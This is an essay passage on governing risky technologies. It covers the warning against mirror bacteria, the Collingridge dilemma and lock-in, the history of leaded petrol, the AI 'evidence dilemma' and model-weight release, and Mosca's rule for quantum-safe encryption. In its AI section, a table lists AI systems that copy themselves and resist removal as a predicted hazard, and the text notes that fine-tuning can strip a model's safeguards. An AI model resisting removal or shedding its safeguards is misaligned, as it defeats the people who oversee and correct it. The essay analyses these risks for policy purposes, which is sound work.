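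The strongest sentence on extreme risks in Bommasani and colleagues' report is a conditional of the kind Nordmann criticised. They write that if the people who expect these risks are right, the costs of inaction now are "extremely high". But they also say they are uncertain whether those people will turn out to be right, and most of what they recommend would help to find out.

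## Mirror bacteria, a risk assessed before the organism exists

In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria unless new evidence shows that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This was a much stricter measure than Bommasani and colleagues later proposed for AI. No mirror bacterium exists, and nobody can yet make one. The group explained its reasons in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, an article in *Science*, and many of its members also wrote a 299-page technical report.

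### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left hand and a right hand. Chemists call this property chirality. Life almost always uses only one of the two forms. Its amino acids, which make up proteins, are left-handed, and its sugars, including those in DNA, are right-handed. Handedness matters because biological molecules work by fitting together. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Katarzyna Adamala, one of the 38 scientists, compares them to gloves, explaining that her left glove won't fit her right hand.

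A mirror bacterium would be a living cell in which all of these molecules had the opposite handedness. The molecules would still fit each other, so the cell should grow and divide much like its ordinary counterpart, but they would not fit the molecules of other living things in the usual way. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), evolution cannot produce such a cell because it proceeds in small steps and could not reverse all of a cell's molecules at once.

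As early as 1992, scientists warned in *Science* that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life", and that anyone who hoped to make them should think about this before starting (quoted in Ireland, *Danger in the mirror*, 2026). Nobody assessed the risk thoroughly for another 32 years. In the meantime, some funders treated mirror cells as an interesting scientific challenge. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for work that aimed to "design, construct, and safely deploy" them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025).

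### Six steps from a molecule to a catastrophe

The scientists' argument can be divided into six steps, which have different kinds of support.

| Step | Main support | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A mirror cell would work like an ordinary one | Mirror enzymes act on mirror molecules | Experiments on parts, extended to a whole cell |
| Somebody could build one, in a decade or more | Progress with the parts, expected cost | Judgement |
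| It could find food | Ordinary bacteria can live on food that has no handedness | Experiments on ordinary bacteria, extended by symmetry |
| Natural enemies would not control it | Most of them attack by fitting handed molecules | Known mechanisms, extended to an untested case |
| Immune defences would often fail | Studies of mirror molecules, people with immune deficiencies | Some experiments, some analogy |
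| Nobody could undo a release | Invasive species, limits of treatment | Analogy and judgement |

Chemists have already made large mirror proteins, long strands of mirror DNA and enzymes that copy it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* reports that one laboratory has made parts of a mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins. But scientists cannot yet build even an ordinary bacterium from non-living molecules, and a mirror one would be harder. According to the blog post *Mirror Life*, Ting Zhu, who has made some of the mirror parts, considers a mirror organism well beyond present-day science.

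The estimate of "at least a decade" allows for this gap, but it is a loose judgement. According to the technical report, making a mirror organism within ten years would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) suggests that $500 million to $1 billion might be enough to shorten the ten years. *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, in The Scientist, puts the cost at about $500 million and the time at ten to thirty years. The highest of these costs is nearly eight times the lowest, so a planner should not rely much on the dates that go with them.

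### Food and enemies

A mirror bacterium could not use much of what ordinary bacteria eat, because its enzymes would not fit most natural sugars and proteins. But some nutrients have no handedness, so both kinds of bacteria could use them. Ordinary *E. coli* can grow on such nutrients, which are present in many environments and in blood, and a mirror *E. coli* should be able to as well. Yasmine Belkaid, who heads the Institut Pasteur and was one of the 38, called the amount of usable food one of the biggest findings, according to a news item by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025).

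Viruses called phages and single-celled predators called protists keep the number of bacteria down. A phage relies on its host to read its genes, so an ordinary phage would almost certainly fail to infect a mirror bacterium. Protists may be able to swallow mirror cells, but it is less clear whether they could digest them.

A population that loses few members can grow even if its food is poor. If a mirror bacterium divided only once every ten days and nothing killed it, one cell would become 68 billion after a year, provided the food lasted. Drexler's imagined assembler could make as many copies in ten hours. But if something killed 7% of the bacteria each day, the population would slowly shrink. Quite a small death rate could therefore determine whether mirror bacteria would spread, and nobody has measured that rate.

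Several scientists raised similar doubts at a workshop in Washington in September 2025. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the speakers' remarks without endorsing them. Karl Thompson said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and that nobody knew how mirror organisms would compete with natural cells. This is a serious objection, because ordinary bacteria could eat the same food as mirror bacteria and many other foods too. Lynn Rothschild and Nicholas Adams warned of survivorship bias. We can study only the organisms that survived, so we may overestimate how well a new one would do.

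### Would the immune system notice?

The body recognises many invaders by the shape of their molecules. It also cuts up an invader's proteins and displays the pieces, which helps other immune cells identify what to attack. James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit whose advisers include eleven of the 38 scientists, told the workshop that the enzymes that do the cutting would not work properly on mirror proteins. He compared a mirror infection to certain inherited immune deficiencies. People who lack one important part of the immune system often die young, and mirror bacteria might get past several parts at once.

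The comparison is limited because ordinary germs can feed on far more of what the body contains, and some have evolved traits that help them cause disease, which a mirror bacterium would lack. But a mirror bacterium might cause disease without these traits. If nothing stopped it from multiplying, its numbers alone could cause something like sepsis, according to AAI.

Experiments on isolated mirror molecules provide some direct evidence. *Adaptive immune responses to mirror antigens* (Stamper, 2026) reports that published studies mostly found weak immune responses to mirror proteins, or none. Many of these studies are old, and ordinary amino acids may have contaminated the samples. Contamination would normally make the response look stronger than it was, so this flaw does not make the findings more reassuring.

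Some evidence suggests that the immune system might still respond to mirror bacteria. *Beyond the immune system countermeasures for mirror life* (Wang, 2026) describes preliminary work in which mice made antibodies against short mirror proteins attached to other molecules. The response was better when the researchers added a substance that boosts vaccines, but nobody has shown that the antibodies protect against anything. Some natural defences do not depend on handedness, and Kamat (2025), in *Mirror Image Biology*, expects these to remain effective, though perhaps more slowly. Sweere (2026), in *Innate immune responses to mirror molecules*, lists others that may still work, including complement, a group of blood proteins that help destroy bacteria. A slow defence might be enough if mirror bacteria grew slowly for lack of nutrients, but nobody knows how fast they would grow in a person.

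*Mirror Bacteria Report* (Cowing, 2024) reproduces the technical report's abstract, which calls it "plausible, even likely" that "sufficiently robust" mirror bacteria could spread unchecked and infect an exceptionally wide range of species. The robustness condition is important because a mirror bacterium might be feeble. Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group, was more cautious. In a statement quoted by IFLScience, he said that "we don't have enough information to make a definitive estimate" of the risk.

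### If mirror bacteria spread

Doctors would have few treatments at first. Most antibiotics work by binding to molecules of a particular handedness, so WHO expects only a few existing ones to work. Scientists could probably develop new drugs and vaccines, but producing enough for everybody would take time, and nobody could treat all the wild animals and plants at risk. The technical report also considers releasing mirror phages to kill the bacteria, but concludes that this would have "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms" (quoted by Hanks in The Debrief).

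The claim that a release would be irreversible has not been directly tested. It follows fairly naturally if the bacteria can live in soil and water and if people and animals spread them, since people have seldom managed to remove a widespread invasive species. If mirror bacteria could not survive for long outside a laboratory, there would be little to reverse. This last step in the argument therefore depends heavily on the earlier ones about food and predators.

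### What people would give up

Mirror molecules have medical uses. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), the body breaks down mirror peptides (short chains of amino acids) slowly, so patients need fewer doses, and the peptides cause fewer allergic reactions. The 38 scientists want this research to continue. A mirror bacterium could make such molecules, much as ordinary bacteria now make insulin, but WHO thinks chemists could make enough of them without one.

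How much risk is acceptable depends on the size of the benefits. Suppose that mirror bacteria would save 100,000 lives by making drugs cheaper, and that an uncontrolled release would kill a billion people. Making the bacteria would then, on average, kill more people than it saved if the chance of such a release were above 1 in 10,000. The limit would be lower if chemists could make most of the drugs without them. The recommendation can therefore be justified without a precise probability, as long as there is reason to think that the harm could really occur.

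Hansson's criteria provide part of that reason, because a mirror bacterium would be new, could spread without limit and would interfere with complex systems. The case for a ban, rather than just an investigation, depends on specific mechanisms, such as the failure of phages to infect mirror bacteria, and on how little people would lose from a ban.

At the National Academies workshop, Michael Imperiale, who had advised the US government on dangerous influenza research, proposed comparing risks with benefits by asking whether an experiment would clearly benefit humanity, whether a safer one could answer the same question, and whether scientists could do it safely. Gerald Epstein of RAND replied that these questions are insufficient "if the risk is credibly ending multicellular life on Earth". Imperiale agreed that no benefit could justify such a risk. The word "credibly" leaves open how much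 evidence of danger is needed.

### Is it too early?

According to the Congressional Research Service, some researchers doubt that it is wise to raise the alarm so early, before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or documented a threat from it. Romy Chakraborty told the workshop that it was premature to identify ways to reduce the risk. A moratorium can also hold up useful research or encourage scientists to move to a country without one.

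Alta Charo, a law professor who has helped write guidance on gene editing, described how a US threat assessment in 2016 listed gene editing as a weapon of mass destruction. Later assessments called it a technology to watch, and eventually they stopped mentioning it. This is some support for waiting, but gene editing was already in use by 2016, so officials could learn from experience. Releasing a mirror bacterium to learn from experience might be irreversible.

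Charo also warned that a moratorium with no criteria for ending it is really a prohibition. An international summit on gene editing in 2015 had advised waiting for a "societal consensus" without defining one. The 38 scientists do give a criterion, "compelling evidence" that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers, but it is hard to see how anyone could fully meet it. Experiments on mirror molecules might show that human immune systems can cope with mirror bacteria, but only making the bacteria could show directly that they are harmless in the sea. The restriction might therefore be permanent in practice, which is easier to accept if the benefits of mirror bacteria really are small.

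Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, whom Ireland interviewed, asks people who think it is too early what signs would show that it no longer was, and who would be responsible for watching for them.

### From a warning to a policy

Scientists and some funders responded quickly. According to Think Global Health, researchers, funders and policymakers at a 2025 biotechnology conference at Asilomar in California signed a statement urging people not to create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". The Institut Pasteur held a meeting in Paris the same year, and at another in Manchester that September, scientists discussed which precursor technologies to restrict. Several US funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, including Renaissance Philanthropy, which published its reasons in November 2025. UKRI, Britain's public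 research funder, took the smaller step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

In July 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Health Policy Forum*. Charo pointed out that nobody has the means to enforce it. In February 2026, WHO published questions and answers that explain the danger and quote the scientists' main recommendation, but WHO did not call for a ban itself. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, recommends clear limits on research and a global forum to agree on them.

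Many of these statements draw on the same technical report, so they are less independent than they may seem. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund also asked for the workshop in Washington, supported the meetings in Paris and Manchester, and sponsored the 2026 session at which Stamper, Sweere and Wang spoke. The examination by the German Central Committee on Biological Safety is better evidence, because the committee did it separately and supported the main findings. The British government also held its own discussion in January 2025. According to the government's *Mirror life*, participants mainly wanted a clear distinction between mirror molecules and anything that can copy itself.

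National governments have done much less than scientists. In a July RAND paper, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) found that governments had not yet set out policy responses or plans for explaining the subject to the public. They recommend that officials use accessible language, be transparent, take care with analogies, adapt the message to each audience, and prepare for objections and misunderstandings. The advice about analogies seems particularly useful because several steps in the argument depend on them. Officials should probably also avoid claims like the one in The Scientist's headline about the end of "all life on Earth", since the report's abstract is about infections in humans, other animals and plants, and does not predict that ordinary bacteria would die out.

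### Why agreement came early

Cuéllar and colleagues contrast mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons. Governments agreed in January 1946 to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy, but by then the United States had used two atomic bombs, and other countries did not want to give up the chance to build their own. Nobody is known to be trying to make mirror bacteria, and few people see much to gain from them.

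The small amount of money involved also made agreement easier. The 2019 American grants came to less than 1% of the lowest estimated cost of a mirror bacterium. No company had a product to lose, and most biologists could accept the recommendation without changing their work.

It also helped that the scientists had a fairly clear end point to rule out, a mirror cell that copies itself. People disagree more about the research that might lead to one. At the workshop, Andrew Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, while Joel Schneider thought that significant obstacles might remain even after that. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would prefer that nobody make a mirror ribosome, but he told Ireland that he could accept its use for manufacturing molecules outside cells if researchers never took the next step. A rule against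 mirror bacteria alone would require researchers to give up almost nothing today, but it would leave this dispute for later, when there may be less time to settle it.

The warning was more persuasive because some of the scientists who gave it had wanted to make mirror bacteria, and scientists have little reason to exaggerate the dangers of their own project. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* reports that Adamala had worked towards a mirror cell. Still, she and the others gave up a distant goal rather than a working technology, and a biologist who wanted to continue would have been unlikely to join the group.

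Nobody has yet had to keep to this agreement when it was difficult. The scientists acted at the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology is easy to stop but its effects are unknown. If their estimate is right, mirror bacteria would not exist in 2026 even without the published warning, so the absence of mirror bacteria is not evidence that the warning worked. Even if nobody ever made them, that would not show that the danger was real. The agreement may also do little to restrain somebody who wants to cause harm, once the technology is within reach.

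Researchers can still test parts of the argument without making a mirror organism. Fady's centre has drawn up a list of such experiments, backed by grants, and he thinks the most important one tests whether the immune system detects mirror molecules. A strong response in mice or in human cells would lower the estimated risk to people. It would reduce concern about insects less, because they do not make antibodies, and it would not show whether anything in the soil could eat mirror bacteria.

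## How hazards become fixed before they are assessed

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria asked people to drop plans to create them before any existed. Most warnings about a technology come later, when factories, customers and careers already depend on it, which makes them much harder to act on. Entrenchment is the process by which a technology or its harm becomes difficult or impossible to reverse.

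In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University described a problem that other writers named the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Both the claim about knowledge and the claim about control have exceptions.

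### How far the dilemma holds

People can sometimes foresee the harm a technology will do. Physicists knew roughly what an atomic bomb would do to a city before they built one. This is consistent with Collingridge's claim, because he wrote only that people know too little to *warrant* control. How much knowledge is enough depends on what people would have to give up to impose control and who has to prove their case. Many biologists accepted the argument against mirror bacteria based on a few plausible mechanisms, since they had almost nothing to lose by accepting it. American doctors knew far more about lead in 1925, including that it builds up in the body and can kill, but officials still decided that this was not enough to keep it out of petrol.

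The claim about control has exceptions too. In September 1967, Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single morning, although every driver was used to the left and every road sign had been placed for it. Governments have also ended nearly all production of CFCs. These cases do not refute Collingridge, who claimed only that late control is difficult.

Early control can also be harder than he suggested. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, lists what control requires, including technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A government may have none of these when a technology is new. The United States had no national environmental regulator until 1970, when leaded petrol had been on sale for 47 years.

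### Keeping choices correctable

Collingridge expected people to make mistakes, a view he took partly from Popper. He wanted them to choose technologies that let them find and correct mistakes cheaply, rather than try harder to predict harms. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. When nobody knew this cost in advance, he preferred the option with low fixed costs, because less money would be lost if the decision was wrong.

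Suppose a country can build one large power station for £1 billion or twenty small ones for £60 million each, £1.2 billion in all. The technology may have a serious fault that would show up only after some stations had been running for a while, and would make them all worthless. If it does, the country would lose the whole £1 billion on the large station, but with the small ones it might find the fault after building five and lose £300 million. The small stations are cheaper on average if the chance of such a fault is above 22%. Below that, being able to stop early isn't worth the extra £200 million, and the large station is the better choice.

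Collingridge also described a trap for planners that he called the hedging circle. Energy planners fear shortages, so they forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers use more because supply is plentiful, which makes the forecast come true. Anyone who scored the forecast would count it as accurate, even though demand might have stayed lower without the stations.

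Genus and Stirling argue that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but neglect most of this answer. They particularly value his view that debate about a technology should continue long after its introduction and include people who usually have no say. But they criticise him for not explaining how to identify everyone a technology will affect, or how to give those people influence over more powerful groups.

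His approach also relies on errors showing up soon and on the damage ending when people stop. A single small release of mirror bacteria might be irreversible, in which case trial and error would not help. His warning signs for inflexible technologies, which include large units, long lead times and heavy capital costs, would also have missed leaded petrol. It went on sale about fourteen months after its discovery, and a penny's worth of additive treated a gallon, yet it stayed in use for decades.

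### Sunk investment and dependent infrastructure

An owner may keep running a plant after a better one becomes available because the money spent building it can't be recovered. Suppose a refinery can make fuel by a dirty process that costs £50 a tonne to run, or by a clean one that costs £45. Building either plant adds £15 a tonne. An owner starting from nothing would choose the clean process, at £60 a tonne instead of £65. But once the dirty plant exists, continuing to run it costs £50 a tonne and switching costs £60, so the owner keeps it until it wears out.

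Other people's equipment may also depend on the plant, and how long that equipment lasts then affects how quickly anyone can change. If drivers replace a tenth of the remaining old cars each year, 35% are still in use after ten years, compared with 71% if they replace a thirtieth. Furlonger (2021) makes this point about South Africa in *How did it take so long to get rid of leaded petrol?*. Millions of old vehicles remained in use there, and the cost of upgrading refineries was harder to bear than in richer countries, according to the article.

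### Returns that grow with adoption

Some technologies become more valuable as more people use them. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same one.

The economist Brian Arthur built a simple model of this process, which he published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time and choose once. Half the customers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose each customer's own preference is worth 3, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. A customer who prefers B then compares

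value of A = number of A users

value of B = 3 + number of B users.

The table shows how this customer's choice changes as A gets further ahead.

| A's lead over B | Gain from choosing A instead of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | B |
| 2 | −1 | B |
| 3 | 0 | Either |
| 4 | 1 | A |
| 100 | 97 | A |

Until one technology leads by more than 3 customers, the lead goes up or down by one with each customer, like a running count of heads minus tails. Once A leads by more than 3, even people who prefer B choose A, and each of them extends its lead. The same happens in reverse if B gets that far ahead. If indifferent customers follow their own preference, one technology reaches a lead of 4 after 16 customers on average, and the two technologies are equally likely to win.

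The model reproduces the Collingridge dilemma in simplified form. At the start, a small subsidy could decide the outcome, but an observer who knew everyone's preferences would still have only a 50% chance of predicting the winner. Later the winner is obvious, but the subsidy needed to make a buyer who prefers B choose it rises with every sale. It has to exceed 1 when A leads by 4, and 97 when A leads by 100.

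The winner need not be the better technology. In an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur considers customers who all have the same tastes. Suppose technology A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with each user, while technology B is worth 8 and gains 2 with each user. The first customer chooses A. The second compares 11 with 8 and also chooses A, as does everyone after that. After a hundred customers, A is worth 110. B would have been worth 208 if they had all chosen it, but with no users it is still worth 8.

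These results depend on Arthur's assumptions. He notes that if the gains from adoption eventually level off, both technologies may survive. He also leaves out firms that own a technology and can set its price. The owner of B might sell it at a loss at first to build up users, which would make it harder for a poor technology to win by accident.

### Was QWERTY a mistake?

The best-known example of such an accident is the typewriter keyboard. In Arthur's 1983 account, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout, and other manufacturers copied it. The reason for the layout disappeared along with the typing bars, but typists had already learned it by then. Arthur mentions a report that the Dvorak keyboard, invented in 1932, was 35% faster.

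*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) examined typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. That is a little too strong, because three of the studies it cites put Dvorak between 2% and 6% ahead, though this is far less than 35%. A typist who lost four weeks of work to retraining and then typed 5% faster would need 80 weeks to make up the loss, so most people could sensibly stay with QWERTY.

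The challenge weakens QWERTY as an example of a market choosing badly, but does not affect the model's other result, that a standard becomes hard to change once most people use it. That result matters more for hazards, because buyers usually ignore harm to other people. A driver choosing fuel in 1930 considered its price and how the engine ran, not the lead that other people's children would breathe. A harmful technology can therefore become the standard without any help from chance, because it is better for the people who buy it.

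### Organisations built around a technology

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term technological momentum for the way a large technical system becomes harder to steer as it matures. Engineers specialise in it, companies earn their income from it, and lawmakers and universities take its existence for granted. In a 1969 article he described German chemists who had learned to make ammonia at very high pressures. When demand fell after the First World War, their company needed work for its skilled staff and equipment, so it turned to making petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to compete, and in 1933 the company obtained a price guarantee from the Nazi government.

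Unlike sunk investment, this can continue after a plant has paid for itself. The owner still has staff who know one process, and they will look for new uses for it. They are also the people a government is likely to ask about its dangers. Collingridge thought that experts tied to an established technology tend to be too optimistic about it. Genus and Stirling also report his point that firms that all expect the same future may compete to improve one design and neglect the alternatives.

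### Harm that stays or spreads

A technology's effects can continue after people stop using it. British exhaust pipes released about 140,000 tonnes of lead from 1970 to the end of the century, according to The Conversation's *Leaded petrol is gone*. Lead is an element, so it does not break down, and much of what was released is still in the soil.

A hazard that reproduces is worse, because the harm can grow after people stop releasing it. Ten years after the last release, a pollutant that declines by 10% a year is down to 35% of its original amount, while an invasive species that grows by 10% a year is 2.6 times as numerous. Early action therefore matters most for hazards like mirror bacteria, because a remedy that would work in the first week could be useless a few years later.

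### Knowledge that nobody can withdraw

After a government closes a factory, people still know how it worked. Early in 1939, Szilard tried to persuade other physicists not to publish their measurements of the neutrons released by splitting uranium. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, and from that one paper physicists anywhere could learn that a chain reaction might be possible.

Publishing knowledge does not give everyone the ability to use it. Making the material for a nuclear bomb is still slow and expensive after more than eighty years, and this has probably done more than secrecy to limit the number of nuclear states. Knowledge can also fade when nobody uses it, as happened with the alternatives to leaded petrol.

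### Leaded petrol, 1921 to 2021

Engines of the 1920s tended to knock, meaning that some of the fuel ignited too early. In December 1921, researchers in Thomas Midgley's laboratory at General Motors found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon prevented this. Midgley later led the work on CFCs. Most of the dates below come from two histories that are strongly critical of the industry, Kovarik's *ETHYL* (2005) and Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Herbert Needleman took part in the later events himself.

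| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1922 | A chemist warns the US Public Health Service of a "serious menace to the public health" |
| February 1923 | Leaded petrol goes on sale |
| October 1924 | Five workers at a New Jersey refinery die of lead poisoning within days |
| May 1925 | The Surgeon General holds a conference, and the makers suspend sales |
| January 1926 | A government committee finds "no good grounds" for a ban |
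| 1937 | At least 70% of American petrol contains lead |
| 1965 | Clair Patterson publishes evidence that modern lead levels are far above natural ones |
| 1973 | The Environmental Protection Agency orders a gradual reduction |
| 1979 | Needleman and colleagues link lead in children's teeth to lower IQ |
| 1996 | The United States bans leaded petrol for road vehicles |
| 2021 | Algeria becomes the last country to ban it |

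In 1922, the Surgeon General asked about the danger of leaded petrol to public health. Midgley replied that the company had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". After the deaths in 1924, New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of the petrol. At the conference the following May, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Other doctors wanted the makers to prove it safe before selling any more.

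The makers had some evidence that leaded petrol was safe. It had been on public sale for 27 months, and nobody had recorded an injury to a motorist. The committee that met after the conference studied 252 people for seven months and found no clear cases of poisoning. It also relied on a company test suggesting that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. Its members knew this evidence was limited. They warned that longer exposure and wider use might cause chronic disease, and they asked for the research to continue.

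The Public Health Service never did that research. For about forty years, nearly all the studies came from the industry, many from Robert Kehoe, medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. Kehoe compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural. Critics objected that the second group had been exposed too. He then tested farmers near Mexico City and found lead in them as well. Collingridge named the general problem of a few experts dominating a field after Kehoe.

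Patterson, a geochemist, came across the mistake while trying to measure the age of the Earth. Lead kept contaminating his samples, so he developed much cleaner methods and used them on old ice and deep-sea sediments. He and his colleagues concluded that people carried several hundred times as much lead as their ancestors had before industry. Kehoe had called the lead levels in his farmers normal, but the farmers had been contaminated like everybody else.

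### Why removal took so long

Ignorance explains part of this delay. In 1925 nobody had shown that small amounts of lead lower children's intelligence, and Patterson's methods did not exist. Of the 74 years between the first warning in 1922 and the American ban in 1996, 43 passed before his paper. But for most of those 43 years the ignorance resulted from entrenchment, because the organisations with money for research had little reason to look for harm and the government had chosen not to look.

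The industry also misled people about the alternatives. Midgley declared in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could reduce knocking. Three years earlier he had written that alcohol and benzene were known to do so, and Kovarik shows that his company had studied alcohol since 1916. The alternatives may not have been as cheap. An alcohol blend needed 10–20% alcohol by volume, and estimates of its price ranged from ten cents a gallon to two dollars. Midgley's claim was false, though there may well have been no alternative as profitable. When the makers of tetraethyl lead took the government to court in 1974, the lawyers on both sides had never heard of the argument in the 1920s.

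Catalytic converters, as well as evidence of harm, led to the removal of lead from petrol. General Motors sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. In 1970 it announced that it would fit new cars with converters, which clean exhaust gases, to meet a new air pollution law. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so General Motors, the largest carmaker, now needed unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency issued its rule on lead in petrol in 1973, six years before Needleman's study of children's teeth. Ethyl sued, and a federal appeals panel set the rule aside in 1974. The full court reversed that decision in 1976, holding that the law allowed the agency to act before anyone had proved actual harm. We cannot tell how long leaded petrol would have lasted without the converter.

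The rest of the delay had little to do with ignorance. In 1985, leaded fuel still made up 40% of American petrol, mostly because people were driving older cars. The World Bank estimated in 1996 that replacing lead would bring health savings worth more than ten times its cost, yet the last country took another 25 years to stop using it, according to Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline*. Old cars, refineries and corruption account for some of this delay. In 2010 the chemical company Innospec admitted bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep up sales of the lead additive.

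Removing the lead did work. The average level of lead in young American children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) quotes a former American official who thinks this may be the biggest success story in the environmental field. But the control came late, and Henderson had proposed a much cheaper control half a century earlier.

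### The evidence dilemma in AI

Bengio and colleagues described a similar problem, which they called the "evidence dilemma", in the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report in January 2025. If governments act on limited evidence about AI, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, they may be unprepared or too late to reduce the risk. In the 2026 edition, they add that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work.

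With leaded petrol, a hasty official judgement became another obstacle to removing the hazard. In 1936, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising the product, on the grounds that it was entirely safe.

Collingridge expected the harms of a technology to become apparent as people used it. The evidence dilemma differs from his because AI models change so quickly that few people may still use a model by the time a careful study of it appears. Waiting may therefore teach less about AI than it did about lead, which was the same substance in 1973 as in 1923.

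### Model weights and dependence

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, copy it or train it further. A company that keeps the weights and offers the model over the internet can correct a fault or withdraw the model. It gives up that control if it publishes the weights. Meta lost that control over its LLaMA model in early 2023, when somebody posted the weights publicly about a week after Meta had shared them with approved researchers.

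If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and each would delete it on request with 99.9% probability, the chance that every copy disappears is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Users can also remove a model's safeguards with a little further training, so a developer who discovers a dangerous ability after release can do very little about it.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but harm is not certain to follow. Most published models have not caused a catastrophe, and a model can become less dangerous as defences improve. Publishing weights also helps keep other choices correctable, because outside researchers can examine the model and a hospital with its own copy does not depend on one supplier. Someone who followed Collingridge could therefore argue for or against publishing weights. A developer can reduce the conflict by offering the model over the internet for some months before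 publishing its weights, although this will not reveal dangers that take longer to appear.

It is harder to say how dependent institutions have become. Bengio and colleagues report in the 2026 edition that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, but this figure doesn't measure dependence. A firm could immediately stop using AI to draft emails, but not to do its accounts if it has dismissed everyone who knew how to do them. The table separates what is already hard to reverse from what people only predict.

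| Mechanism | Already hard to reverse | Only predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk investment | Spending on data centres and chips | Essential services that cannot run without AI |
| Returns from adoption | Widespread habits of use, though many customers can still change models | One system that all other software requires |
| Organisations and interests | Large companies whose income depends on selling AI | Institutions that no longer have staff who can do the work themselves |
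| Persistence or self-replication | Nothing clearly demonstrated outside tests | AI systems that copy themselves and resist removal |
| Knowledge | Published weights and training methods | Published weights of a model that could cause a catastrophe |

Some of the entries under "already" are less worrying than they look. Data centres can run a safer model as easily as a dangerous one, so the money spent on them commits their owners to selling computing power but not to any particular system. But the owners have a strong reason to oppose rules that would leave the machines idle, much as Ethyl opposed the 1973 rule.

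An institution can measure its own dependence on a technology more directly than a forecaster can. A hospital could switch off its AI tools for a day, with staff ready to restore them, and record which work stopped. If it did this every year, it would see its dependence growing while it still had people who remembered how to work without the tools.

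## Deciding how early to act

How early people need to act on a hazard depends partly on the response time, which is the time needed to recognise the hazard, decide on protection and put it in place. This can take decades when the protection involves equipment that many organisations own.

Encryption is a well-documented example. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, a machine that calculates with quantum states, could break RSA, a widely used encryption method. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption standards for the federal government, asked researchers for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. American officials plan to finish switching to them in 2035, 41 years after Shor's paper. Nobody is known to have built a quantum computer large enough to break RSA, so the response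 may still be in time.

### Mosca's rule

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that systems holding long-term secrets need to change well before such a machine exists. His rule for deciding when to start compares three periods:

x = years the data must stay secret

y = years needed to change the systems

z = years until somebody has a code-breaking machine

An organisation should act now if x + y > z, where x is how many years its messages must stay secret, y is how many years it may take to replace its old encryption, and z is how many years remain until a machine can break that encryption. The first two are added because the last message sent before the replacement must stay secret for another x years. A spy can copy a message now and wait for a machine that can read it, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

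Suppose the data must stay secret for 10 years, the change takes 8 years and the machine is 15 years away. Since 10 + 8 is 18, three more than 15, the organisation should have started three years ago. If it starts today, messages it sends in the first five years will no longer need to be secret when the machine arrives. Messages it sends between years five and eight will still be sensitive, and the spy will be able to read them.

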